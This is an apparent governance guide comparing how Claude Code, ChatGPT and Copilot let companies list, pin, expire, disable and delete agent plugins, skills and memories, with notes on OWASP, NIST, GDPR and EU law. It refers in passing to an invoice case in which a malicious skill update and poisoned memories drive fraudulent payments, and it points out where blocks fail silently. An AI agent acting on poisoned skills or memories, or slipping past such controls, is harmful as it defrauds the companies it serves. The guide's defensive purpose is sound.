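Agent products include some of the controls a company needs, and the law requires some deletions. The table compares three groups of products as of late 2026. Features differ between plans, and some are still in preview.

| Question | Claude and Claude Code | ChatGPT's memory | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone list every item? | Users can, in separate lists for plugins, skills and memories | Users see a summary that may leave things out | Users see their own preferences, repository owners see facts about the code, and administrators see their staff's preferences |
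| Does changed content need new approval? | No. Plugins from Anthropic's own marketplaces update automatically | No. ChatGPT revises what it remembers | No, but Copilot checks facts about the code before using them |
| Do items expire? | Memories don't. Skills and plugins: not documented | Saved memories don't | Memories do, after 28 days without use |
| Can an administrator disable an installed copy? | Yes, for many skills and plugins | They can control some memory settings | They can delete preferences and limit where new plugins come from |
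| Does deleting a chat delete the memories made from it? | No, in the current version | No, for saved memories | Not documented |

### What the lists leave out

Each list covers only part of what an agent keeps, so a company still needs its own inventory. Claude Code's list of installed plugins is useful for reviews because, according to Anthropic, it shows when the user last used each plugin and groups those unused for at least two weeks and 10 sessions. Plugins with monitors never appear in that group, because they work without anyone invoking them. The group and the last-used dates also disappear if administrators restrict which *marketplaces* (Claude Code's name for plugin registries) staff may use.

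OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. A detail's absence from the summary is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT has forgotten it.

Copilot keeps two kinds of memory: facts about a code repository, which all Copilot Memory users in that repository share, and each user's personal preferences. Since May 2026, Copilot has shown users which kind a memory is when asking permission to save it, according to GitHub (2026). On business plans, administrators can also export or delete preferences for one person or for everyone.

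### Updates to approved plugins

By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces but not from others. It notifies the user of an update but doesn't ask for approval.

A marketplace's maintainer can pin a plugin to one saved version of its code, or to the hash of a downloadable archive. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that Claude Code refuses to install an archive whose hash doesn't match. Users can't pin the marketplace's catalogue this way. They can only choose a branch or tag, whose contents can change. The pins therefore protect users from a plugin's author but not from someone who takes over the catalogue and changes the pins.

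A version number is a weaker pin. If a publisher changes a plugin without changing its declared version number, existing users keep the old copy, so even an urgent fix doesn't reach them until the publisher raises the number. Neither kind of pin works for plugins that Claude Code builds by running a command on the user's machine, because Claude Code runs the command again in each session. Administrators can block these plugins, including ones already installed.

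Copilot has no human approval step for changed facts. Instead, GitHub says that each fact about a repository cites the code that supports it, and that Copilot compares the citation with the current code before using the fact. This resembles the validity check in the payment-limit example. A personal preference has no code to compare it with, so Copilot uses its own judgement.

### Expiry by use, or not at all

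Copilot's 28-day limit is a form of renewal by use, since the 28 days may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses a memory. The check should stop Copilot from renewing a fact about deleted code. But Copilot could keep renewing a false preference, as with the false bank details in the invoice case.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, but the details it draws from past chats can change as it updates which ones it classes as useful.

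Claude Code makes unused skills less prominent but doesn't revoke them. If skill descriptions take up more than 1% of the context window in total, it drops the descriptions of the least-used skills and keeps their names. Anthropic says the model can still invoke these skills but is less likely to choose them. A company that wants the invoice skill to lapse after 14 days would have to set this up itself, for example with a scheduled job that switches the skill off unless someone has renewed it.

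### Disabling installed copies

Administrators can control Claude Code through *managed settings*, which override users' own settings with a few exceptions. They can set a plugin to "false", which stops anyone from installing it and hides it from the marketplace. This should also switch off installed copies, since users can't override the setting. But Anthropic describes only the effect on new installations, so administrators should test this on one machine first.

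Another setting hides a named skill from the model, but it doesn't work for skills inside plugins and wouldn't hide a renamed copy. The agent might also still open the hidden file with its ordinary reading tool. In an emergency, administrators can stop Claude Code from loading any personal or project skills. This blocks renamed copies too, but it interrupts everyone who relies on such skills.

Claude Code refuses to install or update plugins from a blocked marketplace, but Anthropic doesn't say that plugins already installed from it stop working. If the invoice skill had come in a plugin, blocking its marketplace on day 9 could have left the agents with the malicious version and unable to receive a corrected one. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a similar limit for Copilot, still in preview, that lets a company choose which marketplaces staff can install plugins from.

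Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* says Claude Code fetches settings from Anthropic's servers when it starts and every hour afterwards. It checks a company's device-management policy every 30 minutes. Both routes deliver a new block faster than the daily blocklist in the invoice case, but neither can reach a machine that is offline.

But a block can also fail without warning. If a company delivers managed settings in more than one way, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most settings in the others. For example, if a company already has settings on Anthropic's servers, an emergency block that an administrator adds to the device-management policy would have no effect. The /status command shows which source a machine is using, so someone should check it before an emergency.

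An interactive session doesn't apply a new hook from Anthropic's servers until the developer accepts it. Sessions in Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, never fetch settings from those servers. Cowork sessions that run directly on a user's machine read that machine's device policy instead, but those on Anthropic's machines have no device policy to read.

A marketplace's maintainer can also withdraw a plugin from people who already have it, which goes further than delisting usually does. If the catalogue marks the plugin as removed, Claude Code deletes it from the user's settings at the next start and notifies the user. This requires an up-to-date catalogue on the user's machine, and catalogues from third-party marketplaces don't update automatically by default. Claude Code also can't change managed settings this way, so an administrator who has enabled the plugin for everyone has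 to remove that entry by hand.

Organisations can distribute skills centrally through Claude accounts too. Anthropic says these skills are on by default for every member, and only owners and people with a suitable role can add or remove them. Members can switch them off for themselves. Anthropic says owners can also stop members from creating or uploading skills, which would prevent unreviewed skills from arriving that way.

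### Deleting a chat or a memory

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. It erases deleted chats within 30 days unless the data has been de-identified or OpenAI has to keep it for legal reasons.

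Some of ChatGPT's controls are easy to mistake for deletion. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on. The fraudulent invoices left in the company's inbox pose the same problem.

A guide on the website mythos.one reports that deleting a conversation used to remove it from Claude's memory, but that entries now remain until the user deletes them individually. Someone who learned the old behaviour could easily think they had deleted more than they had. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* distinguishes pausing memory, which keeps the stored entries, from resetting it, which permanently deletes them all. Searching past chats has a separate switch, so Claude may still find the same fact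 in an old conversation after the user turns memory off.

According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking Copilot to "forget this" only downvotes a memory stored in the cloud, and deleting it permanently requires GitHub's settings page. Deleting a fact about a repository removes it for everyone who uses Copilot's memory in that repository.

Copilot handles one kind of lost access well. Each preference belongs to the organisation that was paying for the user's licence when Copilot saved it, and Copilot retrieves only preferences that belong to the organisation currently paying. If an employee moves to another company's licence, Copilot should therefore stop retrieving preferences from the old job.

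### OpenClaw plugins and the MCP Registry

OpenClaw has commands to list, disable, update and uninstall plugins. Uninstalling a plugin removes its settings and its entries in the lists of allowed and denied plugins, but leaves a marker that it is disabled. According to OpenClaw, the software might otherwise reinstall the plugin when repairing itself at startup, because other settings could still refer to the plugin. Reinstalling the plugin doesn't switch it back on. The marker applies to one plugin identifier, so the same code under another identifier would need its own block.

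The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside services through programs called servers. The MCP Registry publishes descriptions of these servers for other catalogues to use. When its maintainers remove a server, they change its status to "deleted", but the description normally remains available. Under the MCP Registry's moderation policy, other catalogues decide whether to drop the server. The policy advises them to keep their copy of each status current, but a catalogue that doesn't will go on listing a malicious server after the Registry has removed it.

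A listing in the registry also isn't evidence that a server is safe. The policy rules out removing servers merely because they have security vulnerabilities, and the registry leaves code scanning to others. A code change from February 2026, visible in a copy on GitCode, lets publishers respond to a vulnerability by marking one version or every version as deprecated or deleted and pointing users to an alternative. This helps new users, but an existing installation benefits only if its software checks the status. The registry is still in preview, and the MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that its data may be reset, so it is unsuitable as a company's only record of what it has approved.

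### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

OWASP's recommendations are voluntary, but they go further than most of these products do. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) recommends pinning prompts, tools and settings by content hash, having an emergency switch that can disable a compromised component everywhere, and expiring memories that nobody has verified. Claude Code's managed settings come fairly close to the emergency switch, at least for machines that receive them. Copilot's 28-day limit only partly follows the advice on memories, because a preference can stay in use without anyone verifying it.

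The *Agentic Skills Top 10* lists skills that change after approval as a separate risk. OWASP's open-source Agent Memory Guard checks what an agent reads from and writes to its memory store. It uses hashes to detect tampering and saves copies for rollback. A hash can show that someone altered a memory, but not that it was false from the start or has become outdated.

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, including ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions. The request imposes no duties, but US federal agencies have to apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. It requires an inventory of system components and rules for software that users install. The catalogue predates agent skills, but a plugin that runs code would very likely count as software.

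### The right to erasure and inferred memories

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a binding law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has handled it unlawfully. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more months for complex requests.

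Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, whoever produced it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. The same reasoning applies to memories that an agent infers. Suppose the supplier's employee stops answering emails, and an agent notes that she is probably on sick leave. The note is her personal data even if it is wrong, and stricter rules apply because it concerns her health.

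She would normally send her request to the invoice company, because it decides what its agents use her details for. The product controls described above would help her only a little, since they mostly work by user account and she doesn't have one. The company would have to search every agent's memories for information about her, including notes that identify her only as "the contact at Marlow Print".

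The right covers items that contain information about her, such as a summary that mentions her. It doesn't cover a skill that the agent wrote with her message in its context if the skill contains nothing about her. Deleting every item derived from her message would therefore remove more than the law requires, though it may be easier than checking each one.

Soft revocation doesn't count as erasure, because the text stays in the store. It is closer to the Article 18 right to *restriction of processing*, under which an organisation marks data and largely stops using it. For example, it can freeze a memory while it checks a disputed fact.

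The GDPR has no general exemption for backups. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies a nearly identical law and accepts in its guidance that erased data may remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites it, provided nobody uses the data in the meantime.

If the company has passed the data to others, it must also tell them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In the invoice case, those recipients could include another firm whose agents received a shared memory.

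### Duties to keep records

Article 17 doesn't apply where the organisation has to keep the data under EU or national law, or needs it for a legal claim. Accounting rules are the most common example of such a law. A UK company generally has to keep its accounting records for six years after the end of the financial year they relate to, so the supplier's employee can't have her name removed from the company's only copy of an invoice.

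This rarely justifies keeping an agent's memory of the invoice, because the company can keep the invoice in its accounts and delete the memory. Memory 1 in the invoice case is an exception, because it helps to explain a fraudulent payment and the company may need it in court. Even then, the company should keep it only in the evidence archive and delete it when the claim is over.

Courts can also order a supplier to keep what its users have deleted. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those deleted by users, because newspapers were suing it for copyright infringement. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

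Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems will also have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless data protection law or another law provides otherwise. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use but processing invoices normally isn't, so a company with agents for both will need separate retention periods for their logs.

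### The Cyber Resilience Act and plugin makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It covers components sold separately, so it can apply to plugins. It mostly exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which probably includes many community skills. The Act defines software as computer code, so a skill that contains only written instructions may also fall outside it, even though those instructions can do as much harm as a script.

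Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security problems, including incidents that could lead to malicious code running on users' systems. An attacker's update to a commercial invoice plugin would count as such an incident. The manufacturer has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, and it also has to inform affected users. A company that buys plugins should therefore give each manufacturer a contact address that someone reads every day.

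Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, usually at least five years, and produce a software bill of materials. They will also have to give users an easy and secure way to permanently remove their data and settings. An uninstaller that leaves a user's data in a hidden folder, with no easy way to delete it, would probably break this rule.

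Where appropriate, security updates will have to install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out. A company that pins its plugins will need to opt out, then review and install urgent fixes itself. If a product doesn't comply, its maker must correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The Act doesn't require a remote switch that disables installed copies, so a customer who wants one has to ask for it in the contract.
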